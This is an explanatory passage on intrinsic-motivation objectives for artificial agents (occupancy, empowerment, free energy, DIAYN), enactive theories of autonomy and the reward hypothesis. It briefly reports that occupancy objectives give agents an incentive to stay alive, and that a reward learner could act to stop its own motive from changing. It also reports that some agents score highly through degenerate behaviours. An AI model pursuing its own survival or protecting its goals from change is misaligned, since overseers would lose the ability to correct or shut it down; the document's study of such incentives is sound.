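Suppose β is 0, so that only the choice of action counts, and γ is 0.9. An agent that always has two choices collects 0.69 per step, which adds up to 0.69/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 6.9. A room that always offers four choices is worth twice as much, about 13.9. If the agent must first take two steps down a corridor with only one way to go, it collects nothing on those steps, and the room's value from the start of the corridor is 0.9² × 13.9 ≈ 11.2. Taking the corridor is therefore better than staying with two choices, even though the agent temporarily has no choice.

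When β is 0, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(γV(s′)), where s′ is the state the action leads to. If one action leads to the start of the corridor and another to the place with two choices, the agent takes the corridor about 98% of the time, as if its goal were to reach the room. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) likewise attributes the apparent goals of such agents to the long-term part of the objective, which keeps them from just maximising entropy at each step. If γ is below about 0.71, the agent gives less weight to the future, and staying put is worth more than taking the corridor.

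The formula also gives the agent a reason to stay alive. A dead agent has only one "action" forever, so death has a value of 0, the lowest possible. This incentive depends on how entropy is measured, and many algorithms measure it relative to a default policy. If the default is to choose evenly among all actions, an agent that does so scores 0 per step whether it has two choices or four, and a dead agent also scores 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that relative entropy removes the preference for having many options. By the same arithmetic, it removes the preference for staying alive.

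Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a simulated arena of four rooms, each with food in a corner. Every step used one unit of energy. An occupancy agent (with β = 0) stored energy and roamed through all four rooms, but headed for food with little or no variation when its energy was low. In effect it had a hunger drive, although its objective did not include food. An agent that maximised food stayed near one food source most of the time, even though they had added enough random actions to match its survival to the occupancy agent's. An agent that moved entirely at random died before exploring much of the arena.

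Moreno-Bote and colleagues show a similar contrast with a simulated four-legged "Ant", in trials that ended if its torso touched the ground. When rewarded for speed to the right, the ant settled on running to the right. When its objective was occupancy, it walked, turned, rotated and jumped. This illustrates the principle but hardly tests it, since the first ant was rewarded for nothing but running right. The four-room comparison is fairer, but a stricter comparison would have included a homeostatic agent, which gains nothing from food when it is full.

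### Empowerment, information gain and free energy

Occupancy has three main rivals. *Empowerment* is the most influence that an agent's actions could have on what happens next. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a\mid s)}\big[H(S'\mid s) - H(S'\mid A,s)\big]$$

The first entropy is high if many different things could happen next. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the agent has chosen its action. An agent with high empowerment can therefore bring about many outcomes and reliably get the one it chooses.

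*Information gain* is the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs. An agent that maximises it looks for the observations from which it will learn the most.

Under the *free energy principle*, an agent minimises the surprise in its observations. In the form Moreno-Bote and colleagues discuss, this means keeping the distribution p of its states close to a target distribution q, for example one concentrated on healthy body temperatures. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which is 0 when p and q are the same.

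The four objectives give different scores even in very simple situations. In one example, a machine has four buttons and four lamps. In one version of the machine, each button lights its own lamp, and in the other, every button lights a lamp at random. The agent already knows how both versions work. The scores below are per press.

| Objective | Each button has its own lamp | Buttons light lamps at random |
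|---|---|---|
| Occupancy, β = 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Occupancy, β = 1 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Empowerment | 1.39 | 0 |
| Information gain about how the machine works | 0 | 0 |
| Free energy, if the target is lamp 1 | press button 1 | all buttons equally good |

An occupancy agent with β = 1 would choose the random machine, and an empowerment agent would choose the reliable one. An agent whose objective was to learn would leave both. A free energy agent would need only one of the four buttons on the reliable machine.

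Moreno-Bote and colleagues nevertheless treat the other three objectives as variations on occupancy. A negative β penalizes unpredictable outcomes, which approximates empowerment. A large β, with the agent's beliefs as its states, approximates information gain. Free energy requires a large β and an added reward for being near the target. The approximation to empowerment can be poor, though. If ten buttons all light the same lamp, the choice of button has an entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 and the outcome is predictable, so the occupancy formula gives 2.3 for any β, while empowerment is 0 because the choice doesn't affect the outcome.

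### The dark room

The usual objection to the free energy principle is that it implies people would sit in dark rooms. Someone who only wanted to stay close to their preferred states would never have a reason to leave a dark room with food, water and shelter, but real people do leave.

Defenders of the principle reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects. The target describes how that kind of creature normally lives, and most creatures' lives include light, movement and company. Suppose a person's target is half their time indoors and half outdoors. Their divergence from the target is 0 if they split their time equally and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if they never go out. The reply works here only because the target already includes variety, and the objection would still hold for a target that covered only food, water and warmth.

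Another possible reply draws on *active inference*, a theory of action based on the principle. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) describes a version in which the agent minimises *expected free energy*, which has one term for straying from preferred states and another for ambiguous observations. The second term drives the agent away from noisy observations, but not from monotonous ones such as those in a black, silent room. The agent expects to see black there and always does, so the observations are unambiguous and the term is 0.

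Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared three of the objectives in a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Either source could be empty, and an agent could detect this only while standing on it, because its readings elsewhere were random. Each step used one unit of energy, and an agent died when it had none left. The occupancy agent switched between the two sources, depending on its energy and its beliefs about the food. The active inference and empowerment agents each stayed mostly around one source.

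This is close to staying in a dark room, even though the active inference agent's target rated all positions and all energy levels above zero as equally good. At each step, the agent compared only its next state with the target, so visiting every cell in turn scored no better than returning to the same few. The agent also got one clear reading at the food source, which reduced ambiguity. The result may not hold for all active inference agents, since the designer's score for death affects how cautious they are. Moreno-Bote is also one of the originators of occupancy, so a replication by proponents of active inference would be useful.

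### How the objectives stall

The occupancy objective has its own version of the dark-room problem. Moreno-Bote and colleagues imagine a roulette table with so many possible bets that a gambler would maximise path entropy by playing for ever. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested a similar case by making one of their four rooms "noisy", so that any action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a β above 0 were either drawn to the room or repelled by it, depending on γ.

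Belikov has collected many other ways in which intrinsic objectives can stall:

- An empowerment agent can end up "camping on a toy", for example a switch with many settings. The switch gives it many reliable outcomes, so it has no reason to do anything else.
- A robot with a notebook can score highly by filling it with random symbols, because the notebook later shows exactly what the robot did.
- Two agents can exchange meaningless messages. If one picks from 16 messages at random and the other always gives a matching reply, the first has 4 bits of influence per exchange and neither has achieved anything.
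- Agents that measure empowerment one step ahead can miss obvious opportunities. If a lamp lights only when two successive choices differ, neither choice has any influence by itself, although together they control the lamp.
- An agent that seeks information about the present state of the world can throw dice for ever, because every throw tells it something new.

He also discusses DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"). A DIAYN agent receives a random skill number at the start of each run, and a classifier predicts the number from the states the agent visits. The agent gets more reward when the classifier assigns a higher probability to the right number, so it learns a recognisably different behaviour for each one. But if it starts in the middle of a circular field, it can divide the area around it into wedges, one per skill, without ever going far, and adding skills might only make the wedges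 thinner.

Belikov doubts that changes to the agent alone can solve this problem, and suggests making energy scarce. If an agent's movements became weaker and noisier as its energy fell, its empowerment would fall too, so it would have to leave its toy regularly to find food. He proposes experiments to test this but has not run them. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid world gives some reason for doubt. Energy was scarce there, but the empowerment agent still spent most of its time around one food source. Scarcity can evidently make an agent return to its food, but exploration may require something else.

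Combining objectives may help, since a novelty bonus would push the DIAYN agent out of the middle of its field. But Belikov warns that even a fixed combination can be exhausted, because an agent that has found a limited set of high-scoring behaviours may cycle through them forever. He thinks that open-ended behaviour also requires a growing supply of challenges, such as competitors that keep improving, or learned objectives that change as old behaviours become common. If he is right, one fixed objective might be enough to start varied behaviour but not to keep it developing.

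### Twenty objectives and nine flies

Animals can provide evidence about which objective is closest to the truth. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 intrinsic motivation algorithms with recordings of nine fruit flies. Brezovec and colleagues made the recordings while the flies walked on a floating ball in the dark, with their heads held still. Activity in one brain region weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later.

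Kutscher and colleagues gave each algorithm the same simulated fly body and nearly the same neural network. Ten times a second, the network chose one of seven movements: walking forward, two kinds of left turn, two kinds of right turn, stopping or grooming. Each agent made 50 million choices in training, moving among obstacles and smells and learning only from its intrinsic reward. The researchers then stopped the learning and put the simulated fly on a virtual ball without sight or smell. They recorded nine half-hour runs per agent, to match the nine flies, and tested how well activity in the network predicted later turns.

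DIAYN matched the flies best. In the table, 50% is chance, and turning bias is the logarithm of the ratio of right to left turns. The correlations concern a pattern in a region of the fly's brain, where the difference in activity between the left and right halves follows turning speed and their sum follows forward speed. The researchers searched the artificial networks for the pair of activity components that best reproduced this pattern.

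| | Flies | DIAYN | Same network, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns predicted from neural activity | 66.5% | 82.1% | 53.9% |
| Turns predicted from earlier movement | 60.5% | 74.7% | 52.3% |
| Spread of turning bias between individuals or runs | 1.90 | 2.27 | 0.34 |
| Correlation with turning speed | 0.191 | 0.153 | 0.021 |
| Correlation with forward speed | 0.429 | 0.413 | 0.113 |

Nine of the 20 agents, including two of the four empowerment agents, never turned or turned in only one direction. In the other two empowerment agents, network activity predicted turns no better than chance. The only other agent to come close to the flies used Never Give Up, an algorithm that rewards unfamiliar observations.

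DIAYN's turns were considerably more predictable than the flies'. Kutscher and colleagues emphasise that neural activity predicts turns somewhat better than movement does in both cases, and by the same ratio, about 1.1. But the agent's raw body sensations alone predicted 79.1% of turns, so its network added only 3 percentage points. The researchers also trained each algorithm only once, so another run could have produced a different ranking.

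A more basic problem is that the predictions may mostly reflect lasting habits. Some flies turned almost exclusively one way. One made 140 left turns and 2 right turns, and another made 27 left and 543 right. Kutscher and colleagues pooled the turns of all the flies, so a program could do well just by identifying the fly. From the turn counts they list, such a program could reach about 63%, not far below the 66.5% from brain activity. DIAYN's runs differed even more in their bias, since each used a single skill for the full half hour. Kutscher and colleagues interpret the brain activity as a sign of a persistent strategy, not of a decision about a particular turn.

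In that case, DIAYN may have won because it rewards behaviours that are easy to tell apart, a tendency Belikov criticises. A population with some left-turners and some right-turners shows such behaviours. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that these differences could help a fly population cover more ground even if each fly has only one fixed strategy. The study cannot settle the dispute between the four objectives, because neither occupancy nor free energy was among the 20 algorithms.

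### Whether the regress ends

A single objective does end the regress inside the agent. The occupancy agent in the four rooms needed no higher rule for when to eat and when to explore, because both followed from the same formula. But a fixed reward for food would also end the regress, since it too is single and permanent. The regress argument therefore supports having one top objective but not any particular one, so the case for occupancy has to rest on the behaviour it produces.

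Moreno-Bote and colleagues mention survival as another candidate for the fixed objective, and list the choice between theories as an open question. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues make the choice less arbitrary by proving that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that gives more credit for rarer paths, changes smoothly with probability and adds up over the parts of a path. Someone who values control more than variety can accept the proof and still prefer empowerment.

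A designer who chooses occupancy still has to set γ and β, decide which states count as death, and list the possible actions, all of which affect what the agent will pursue. For example, dividing "turn left" into ten slightly different turns makes places where the agent can turn left more attractive, although the agent can do nothing new there. These choices resemble setting the dish-washing robot's weights, but their consequences are harder to foresee.

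In animals, natural selection could have produced the fixed objective. The regress would then end in a cause instead of another goal, which seems a satisfactory place to stop. However, selection keeps whatever helped an animal's ancestors reproduce, and this could just as well be a collection of rough drives as one fixed objective. In an artificial agent, a person still chooses the objective at the top of the hierarchy. Supporters of the fifth view look for one that nobody has to choose, and believe they have found it in systems that must act to stay in existence.

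## The view that only a self-maintaining system has goals of its own

The fifth view comes from the *enactive approach*, a school of philosophy and cognitive science that treats the mind as something a living body does by acting in the world. Its supporters argue that nothing can matter to a system unless the system has to keep itself going and could fail. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium eventually falls apart without food. A machine that stays equally intact whether it succeeds or fails can still reach goals, but on this view those goals belong to whoever built or uses it.

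The approach started from *autopoiesis* ("self-production"), Maturana and Varela's term for how a living cell keeps making its own parts. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) explain that later enactive work extends this theory and perhaps departs from it. Some enactive researchers look for self-maintenance in behaviour as well as in chemistry, which makes their work relevant to robots.

### Thermostat, battery robot, bacterium

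*How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) defines an autonomous system as several processes that together create and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. The processes have an identity if they form a closed network, in which each depends on at least one of the others. They may also depend on things outside the network, such as food. Conditions are precarious if the processes would run down outside the network, even with everything else unchanged.

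One example of a self-maintaining system is a cycle of chemical reactions in which each reaction produces something that another one needs. With enough raw material, the cycle keeps itself going. The reactions in a living cell also build a body with a boundary.

A *norm*, in this literature, is a standard by which an activity can go well or badly for the system itself. Barandiaran and Egbert (2014), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following*, point out that a bacterium can fail to climb a sugar gradient, but it makes little sense to say that a planet fails at anything. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, derive such standards from what the rest of the system needs. On their account, the heart's function is to pump blood at a certain rate because the liver, the lungs and the other organs rely on it. A rival theory says that a trait's function is whatever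 effect led natural selection to favour it. Barandiaran and Rama look only at how the system works now, so the fact that a machine was designed should not by itself prevent it from having norms.

On the enactive view, a thermostat has no goals of its own, because a cold room does it no harm. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, note that such control systems can measure their performance at every moment, but only against a target that someone else has set.

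A robot that looks after its battery has more at stake, since it stops when the battery is flat. A designer can also leave more of the behaviour open. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe a robot instructed to drive to a green light when its charge is low, then one that must somehow keep its battery charged, then one that must simply explore indefinitely. The last might find a source of energy that its designer never thought of, but the designer still chose its goal of exploring indefinitely. The robot's body also survives when the battery runs out, and someone can recharge it a year later.

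A bacterium's enzymes and membrane constantly break down, and only the metabolism they carry out can replace them. If metabolism stops for long enough, the bacterium can't restart it. A robot's motor, by contrast, lasts about as long on a shelf as in the robot, so running the robot does little to preserve its parts. The difference is a matter of degree, because some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores, and an abandoned robot eventually rusts.

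### An agent that instructs itself

Di Paolo and Iizuka tried the shortcut of giving an agent a part that chooses its goals. They adapted an experiment by Randall Beer in which a simulated agent moves left and right beneath falling objects and detects them with a fan of sensor rays. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies and varies the best candidates, produced the neural network that controlled the agent. One input to the network carried an instruction. At 0 the agent had to catch circles and avoid diamonds, and at 1 it had to do the opposite. The best agents, which could also widen or narrow the fan of rays, followed either instruction with a success rate above 85%.

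The researchers then replaced the experimenter who gave the instruction with an oscillator of two artificial neurons, which they designed by hand and connected to the instruction input. The oscillator ran through its cycle when nothing was in view. When an object appeared, the oscillator settled at a high or low output, depending on where it was in its cycle. The instruction therefore depended on both the agent's internal state and its surroundings. The agent caught some circles and avoided others, and an observer might have called it capricious.

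This agent produces its own goals while running, but Di Paolo and Iizuka deny that it is autonomous. They argue that the oscillator could just as well operate the agent by remote control from another room. It has taken over the human controller's job, and it is part of the agent only because the designer drew the boundary around both. Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that "autonomy is not a function" but a property of how the whole system is organised, so no part or group of parts can supply it by doing a particular job.

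The remote-control argument seems too strong on its own. If surgeons could move part of a person's brain into another room and connect it by radio, the person would presumably still have goals of their own. The oscillator differs because it does not need the rest of the agent. It would keep running as before even if the agent never caught anything again, so the network is not closed. But this follows from the definition of autonomy, and Di Paolo and Iizuka call the agent a "computer-enhanced thought experiment". No result here refutes the view that choosing goals in response to inner and outer conditions is enough for autonomy.

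### A preference that no single variable holds

The second agent in *Toward Spinozist Robotics* (Iizuka and Di Paolo, 2007) is based on Spinoza's idea that each thing strives to persevere in its being. In the paper's dynamical version of this idea, a system is in tension when its current state makes its own organisation change, and satisfied when its organisation stays the same.

The agent was a simulated round robot with two motors and with sensors for two kinds of light, A and B. Ten artificial neurons controlled it: four for sensing, two for the motors and four in between. The strength w of the connection from neuron i to neuron j changed as the robot moved about:

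$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta_{ij}\, z_i\, p(z_j)$$

Here z is a neuron's firing rate, between 0 and 1, and η is a learning rate. For the four neurons in between, the function p is zero if the receiving neuron fires at a rate between 0.15 and 0.40 or between 0.60 and 0.85. Outside these ranges, p has the sign that tends to push the neuron back into one of them. The network therefore keeps rewiring itself until its neurons settle into these ranges. The researchers assigned one range of each neuron to light A and the other to light B.

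Evolution set the initial connections, learning rates and other parameters in populations of 60 robots. The robots had to approach a single light, or the steady one of two lights when the other was blinking. Their score was

$$(F_D + F_P) \times F_H$$

F_D measured how much closer the robot got to the light, F_P measured how long it stayed nearby, and F_H measured how well its neurons stayed within the ranges for that light. Selection thus linked each behaviour to a pattern of firing, but it never rewarded a robot for preferring one steady light to another.

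Iizuka and Di Paolo then showed one successful robot 100 successive pairs of steady lights, A and B, in changing positions. Its ancestors had never faced this situation. The robot always went to one light in each pair. It chose B for about the first 25 pairs and A for about the next 35, and it changed its preference four times in all. When they froze the connections at the 20th or the 50th pair, the robot kept its current preference for the rest of the test.

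They also swapped the two lights during a single trip towards light A that normally took about 750 time steps. After an early swap, the robot followed A to its new position. If the swap came after about step 350, the robot went to light B instead, because B was now so close. In another version, they removed A and left only B. For most timings of the removal, the robot ignored B, although evolution had selected it for approaching any single light.

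To measure how committed the robot was, the researchers reset it to its exact state at various points in the series and varied the angles of the lights. In its state at the 20th pair, it went to B from almost every angle, and at the 50th, it nearly always went to A. At the 25th and 95th pairs, its choice depended on where the lights were. The robot therefore alternated between committed periods, when its surroundings hardly affected its choice, and periods when they could change it. It also switched more often when the lights were at random positions, averaging 1.16 switches per 100 pairs, compared with 0.25 when each new pair appeared at the same angles to its body.

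Di Paolo and Iizuka consider such open periods essential to autonomous behaviour. Their example is a person who puts down a page, hears a car horn, looks out of the window, notices the neglected garden and decides to work there. Robots evolved to seek a goal reliably tend to hover around it, because selection for robustness removes the instability that would let them turn to something else.

The researchers conclude that a preference has no location in the agent. The preference constrains the agent's behaviour, and the behaviour maintains or changes the preference. They contrast this with models that store motivation as an internal variable, and with models in which noise moves a system from one fixed attractor to another. In the landscape of wells for eating and drinking, the attractors are not fixed, since growing thirst can remove a well, but the designers still included thirst as a variable.

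No single number holds the robot's preference, but the connection strengths may well store it across many numbers, since the preference survived when the connections were frozen. The experiment cannot settle this, because the robot also kept its neural activity. One could test it by copying the frozen connections into a robot with fresh activity and seeing which light it prefers. Robots that linked both behaviours to their firing ranges were also hard to evolve, and the detailed results come from only one of them. The series that Iizuka and Di Paolo analysed most closely had over three times as many switches as the average.

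They do not claim that their agent is autonomous. Its body and most of its wiring are never at risk, neither light gives it energy, and its firing ranges are arbitrary and fixed. The next step would be an agent whose stable ranges arise from its own history. They write that such an agent would create goals instead of switching between two that someone had provided.

### Goals as passing attractors

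Barandiaran and Rama try to explain how one agent could come to have many goals, starting from habits. Repeating a habit strengthens the nerves, muscles and surroundings that support it. Habits also depend on one another, as reaching for the fridge door depends on a leg carrying one's weight. A web of habits can thus maintain itself somewhat as a cell does, and keeping the whole web going is the agent's most general goal.

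Particular goals are *transient attractors* within this web. They can't be ordinary attractors, because if a goal were simply the state in which a system ends up, no system could ever fail, and every animal's main goal would be to die. A goal also usually fades once the agent has reached it. Barandiaran and Rama compare behaviour to a ball rolling on an elastic sheet, where the ball's weight keeps reshaping the slopes that guide it. The agent corresponds to the whole system that shapes the sheet, not to the ball.

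Goals are also nested. Someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass needs both the drink and the glass, and can get each in several ways. If the fridge is empty, the person tries the pantry, then a shop, then a café. The empty fridge counts as a failure because the higher goal still requires the drink. If every way of getting the drink failed, the person would have to move up a level and find another way to feel at home at the party.

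From this, Barandiaran and Rama derive requirements for truly goal-directed behaviour:

- It must begin in relation to the goal. A walker who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.
- On the way, the agent must be able to correct for disturbances and get round obstacles.
- Success must lead on to something else, and failure to an adjustment, another method or giving up. Blind repetition does not count.

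The patrol robot meets part of the second requirement, since it resumes its rounds after a disturbance, but turning back a third of the way to the gate has no consequences for it. The painting robot meets more of the requirement, because it detects when its conditions of satisfaction are met and moves on. An ordinary planning program could also try other methods and give up. Barandiaran and Rama would still deny that any of these machines has purposes of its own, because failure does not threaten the machine's own organisation. On their view, a system must therefore maintain itself as well as meet the behavioural requirements.

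Their main example is a mistake that infants make at about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it. The adult then hides it at B in full view, but after a few seconds' delay the infant searches at A again. On this account, the habit of reaching to A conflicts with the goal of getting the toy. Iizuka and Di Paolo report that Wood and Di Paolo reproduced these errors, and their disappearance with age, using the same mechanism of two firing ranges. This is some evidence that habits and goals can compete in this way, but not that goals require self-maintenance, because nothing in that mechanism has to keep itself in existence.

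Barandiaran and Rama leave a precise mathematical account of transient attractors for later, but they expect truly goal-directed behaviour to show *pink noise*, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. This would be a weak test, since many electronic components also produce pink noise.

### A loop for acquiring new goals

Self-maintenance alone does not explain why an agent would take on more than it already does. In *Learning autonomy in two or three steps*, Andringa, van den Bosch and Vlaskamp (2013) propose a development loop with three kinds of reward. In safe surroundings, the agent explores and finds novelty rewarding. It then connects its discoveries with what it already knows, and finds these new connections rewarding too. When a problem comes up, it uses what it has learned to regain control, which is the third reward. Success gives it the confidence to explore further.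 Over many rounds, it learns to maintain good conditions in more of its surroundings, with less help from others.

Persistent failure breaks the loop. Andringa and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which dogs given inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. They also predict that an artificial agent's upbringing would shape its character. An agent raised in insecurity, for instance, would mostly experience the reward for control, and come to suppress diversity and seek out authorities that keep order. For a balanced upbringing, they recommend that robotics laboratories work with low-tech, self-sustaining farms.

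The proposal has no equations or implementation. It also relies heavily on broad claims about the left and right halves of the brain, though the loop could work without them. The rewards are a bigger problem from an enactive standpoint, because someone would have to define novelty, relation and control for an artificial agent, and the standards would again come from outside the agent.

### Whether a program can be precarious

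Simulated agents, including homeostatic ones, die only by a rule that their designer wrote, so a critic can say that they have nothing to lose. Di Paolo and Iizuka reply that a model of autonomy need not be autonomous, because its purpose is to explain autonomy. They even accept that simulating a self-sustaining pattern of neural activity might not produce an autonomous agent.

This reply defends the models but concedes the point about the agents in them. A bolder reply would distinguish two ways of programming failure. A designer can write an explicit rule for when the agent dies, or can write only local rules for how simulated parts form, interact and wear out, so that whether the parts hold together depends on how those rules play out. In the second case, the designer has not specified which collection of parts must survive or how. The designer has still chosen the laws, but a real cell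 does not choose the laws of chemistry either.

Di Paolo and Iizuka similarly recommend that designers of artificial autonomy set up conditions under which an identity can form by itself. They warn that this takes more skill than ordinary design, because evolution often converges on mediocre solutions. In an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey, a robot had to learn whether a light stood next to its target or far away from it. When the researchers rewarded only finding the target, the robots evolved a fixed strategy, such as always moving left, which works half the time. Robots that learned to use the light evolved only when the researchers also rewarded approaching it in the early generations.

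### Goals that cost survival

People go on hunger strike and climb mountains that may kill them. If all norms came from staying alive, these goals would be malfunctions. Barrett raises a related problem with the original enactive theory, in which the only norm for a system is to stay within the range of states it can survive. All states within that range are then equally good, so the theory doesn't explain why a creature would want more than to persist.

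Part of the answer is *adaptivity*, an organism's ability to regulate itself before it reaches its limits. According to Barandiaran and Moreno, this requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the rest of the organism. A bacterium that can respond to a falling sugar level has a basis for treating some survivable states as worse than others. Barrett agrees that adaptivity clarifies the link between self-maintenance and meaning, but thinks the problem remains. Ranking states by their distance from death would put the safest state first, which doesn't fit people who choose to climb mountains despite the danger.

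The web of habits offers a better answer, because a person may be maintaining a way of life as well as a body. A hunger striker could preserve their identity as an activist while harming their body. Di Paolo and Iizuka similarly hold that metabolism makes such values possible without fully determining them. The record-holding pub visitor was perhaps maintaining his identity as a man who visits pubs, but one could explain any persistent behaviour this way. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure how a person's habits depend on one another, and predict from this which goals the person will make sacrifices to defend.

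### Habits without a living body

If a web of habits can have norms of its own, it is unclear why it would need a living body. A habit in a simulated robot can reinforce itself, and so can a compulsion that harms the person who has it. Barandiaran and Rama reply that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, and that an agent has an identity that its actions can help or harm only when many of its habits depend on one another. They do not say how many habits this takes or how interdependent the habits must be.

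A simulated agent could in principle have such a web too. Barandiaran and Rama describe the web as supported by and embedded in a biological body, but leave aside how the body's norms carry over to behaviour. Di Paolo and Iizuka call it an open question whether higher levels of identity are possible without physical self-construction. The answer matters for the fifth view because, if the web is enough, software could have goals of its own without being alive. If a living body is also necessary, the similarity between habits and metabolism is not enough to show that a goal belongs to the agent.

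No existing machine settles whether only a self-maintaining system can have goals of its own. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether each kind of AI can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standards it uses are its own. Systems that learn from labelled examples meet neither condition. A reinforcement learner can evaluate the long-term results of its actions, but its reward function comes from outside. Agents with intrinsic rewards, or with goals they have discovered, depend less on standards fixed in advance. However, Rafiee and Sutton write that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized".

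Rafiee and Sutton offer no way to measure such autonomy, and they ask whether an artificial agent would have to maintain its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. Homeostatic agents already regulate a battery or something like it. An agent that maintained its hardware would have to detect and repair damage, which would make it more like the bacterium. Maintaining competence is closest to maintaining the web of habits, and software could do it. Some agents that follow learning progress already return to skills they are losing, but only because a designer rewarded changes in success.

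## Whether one reward function can express changing motives

An agent rewarded for learning progress keeps changing its interests, although its reward function stays the same. Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in his *reward hypothesis* that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If he is right, a well-chosen reward can account for changing motives without a separate theory.

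### Putting the motive into the state

The case for the hypothesis depends on what the designer includes in the state. The homeostatic rule rewards the patrol robot more for recharging a low battery than for topping up a nearly full one. If the state is only the robot's location, no function of the state can give both rewards. If the state also includes the battery level, as in Yoshida and colleagues' homeostatic agents, a single function covers every case. With three locations and eleven battery levels, the robot then has 33 states instead of 3.

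The learning robot already used this method. Its state recorded the last gate it inspected, so the reward function could give +1 for inspecting the other gate. The state can also include the robot's current commitment. An inspection could then earn 1 if the robot is committed to that gate and 0 otherwise. The robot's motive changes whenever its commitment flips, but the reward rule stays the same.

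A designer could even reproduce Reverdy and Koditschek's robot exactly. The state would consist of the robot's position, motivation and urgencies, and the reward would penalize any departure from the velocity that the original equations prescribe:

$$r = -\left(\dot{x} - \dot{x}_{\text{equations}}\right)^2$$

Suppose the robot is at the midpoint, with 93% of its motivation on the east gate and 3% on the west. The equations then move it east at a speed of 0.90. The robot earns 0 for moving this way, −0.81 for standing still and −3.24 for driving west at the same speed. The highest total any policy can earn is 0, and only the original patrol earns it. The same construction works for any motive that follows a definite rule.

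This proves less than it seems to, because the reward contains the whole motivational model, and the robot earns it by doing what the model already prescribes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) object similarly to defining goals by behaviour, because an agent would need no intelligence beyond the ability to carry out a given policy to achieve such a goal.

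The simpler rule, a reward of 1 for inspecting the gate the robot is committed to, leaves the robot something to work out but produces a different agent. Suppose each trip takes three steps and the commitment flips after every inspection. At γ = 0.9, patrolling has a discounted return of about 3.0. If the robot found a way to stay committed to the gate in front of it, it could earn 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 10. Because the motive is part of the state, a learner that maximised this reward could plan around it and would try to stop it from changing. The original robot would not, because it follows whatever motive it has at the moment.

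### Tasks that no reward captures

A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the latest step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward can capture certain tasks a designer might have in mind. In one version of the problem, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward captures it if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one.

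One of their examples has only two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. Imagine that the patrol robot visits its gates in turn and shows a red or green lamp at each. The designer wants different colours at the two gates but does not care which gate gets which. Let a and b be the rewards for red and green at the east gate, and c and d the rewards for red and green at the west gate. One round then earns:

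| | Red at west | Green at west |
|---|---|---|
| Red at east | a + c | a + d |
| Green at east | b + c | b + d |

The two acceptable patrols earn a + d and b + c, for a total of a + b + c + d. The two unacceptable patrols have the same total, so the acceptable patrols cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. This is still true if the reward for the second lamp is discounted.

Another of their examples is closer to motivation. In a grid where the state is the agent's position, no Markov reward captures the task "always move in the same direction". This task involves commitment, since the agent may pick any direction but must then stick to it.

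Both problems disappear if the state also includes the colour of the last lamp or the direction of the last move. The robot can then receive a reward of 1 for changing colour, or for keeping its direction. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* recommends using it to discover that the state lacks information the task requires.

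Tasks that no Markov reward can express do not seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues drew random tasks for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found such tasks in nearly every setting they tried. The share was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

In a second kind of example, the designer cares about a situation that never arises. Someone might want a robot that would stop for a child, although no child ever enters the yard. A policy that would stop earns exactly the same reward as one that would not, and more memory does not change this. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that goals concern only what happens. This is a real restriction, because people often describe motives by what someone would do in other circumstances.

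### The conditions under which the hypothesis holds

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
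- **Transitivity:** preferences never run in a circle.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers A to B still prefers it when both carry the same chance of turning into C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t before two futures multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

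The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee a utility u for every history. One can already turn this into a reward by paying the agent the change in utility at each step, but the reward then depends on the entire history. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. With t·h standing for step t followed by history h, it gives

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

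A motive that depends on history violates the fifth axiom. The patrol robot prefers to inspect whichever of the east and west gates it did not inspect last, so its preference reverses after each inspection. The axiom does not allow this, because a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink the difference between two options but not reverse it. Recording the last gate inspected in every observation fixes the problem, because "inspect west after east" and "inspect west after west" become different steps with different rewards.

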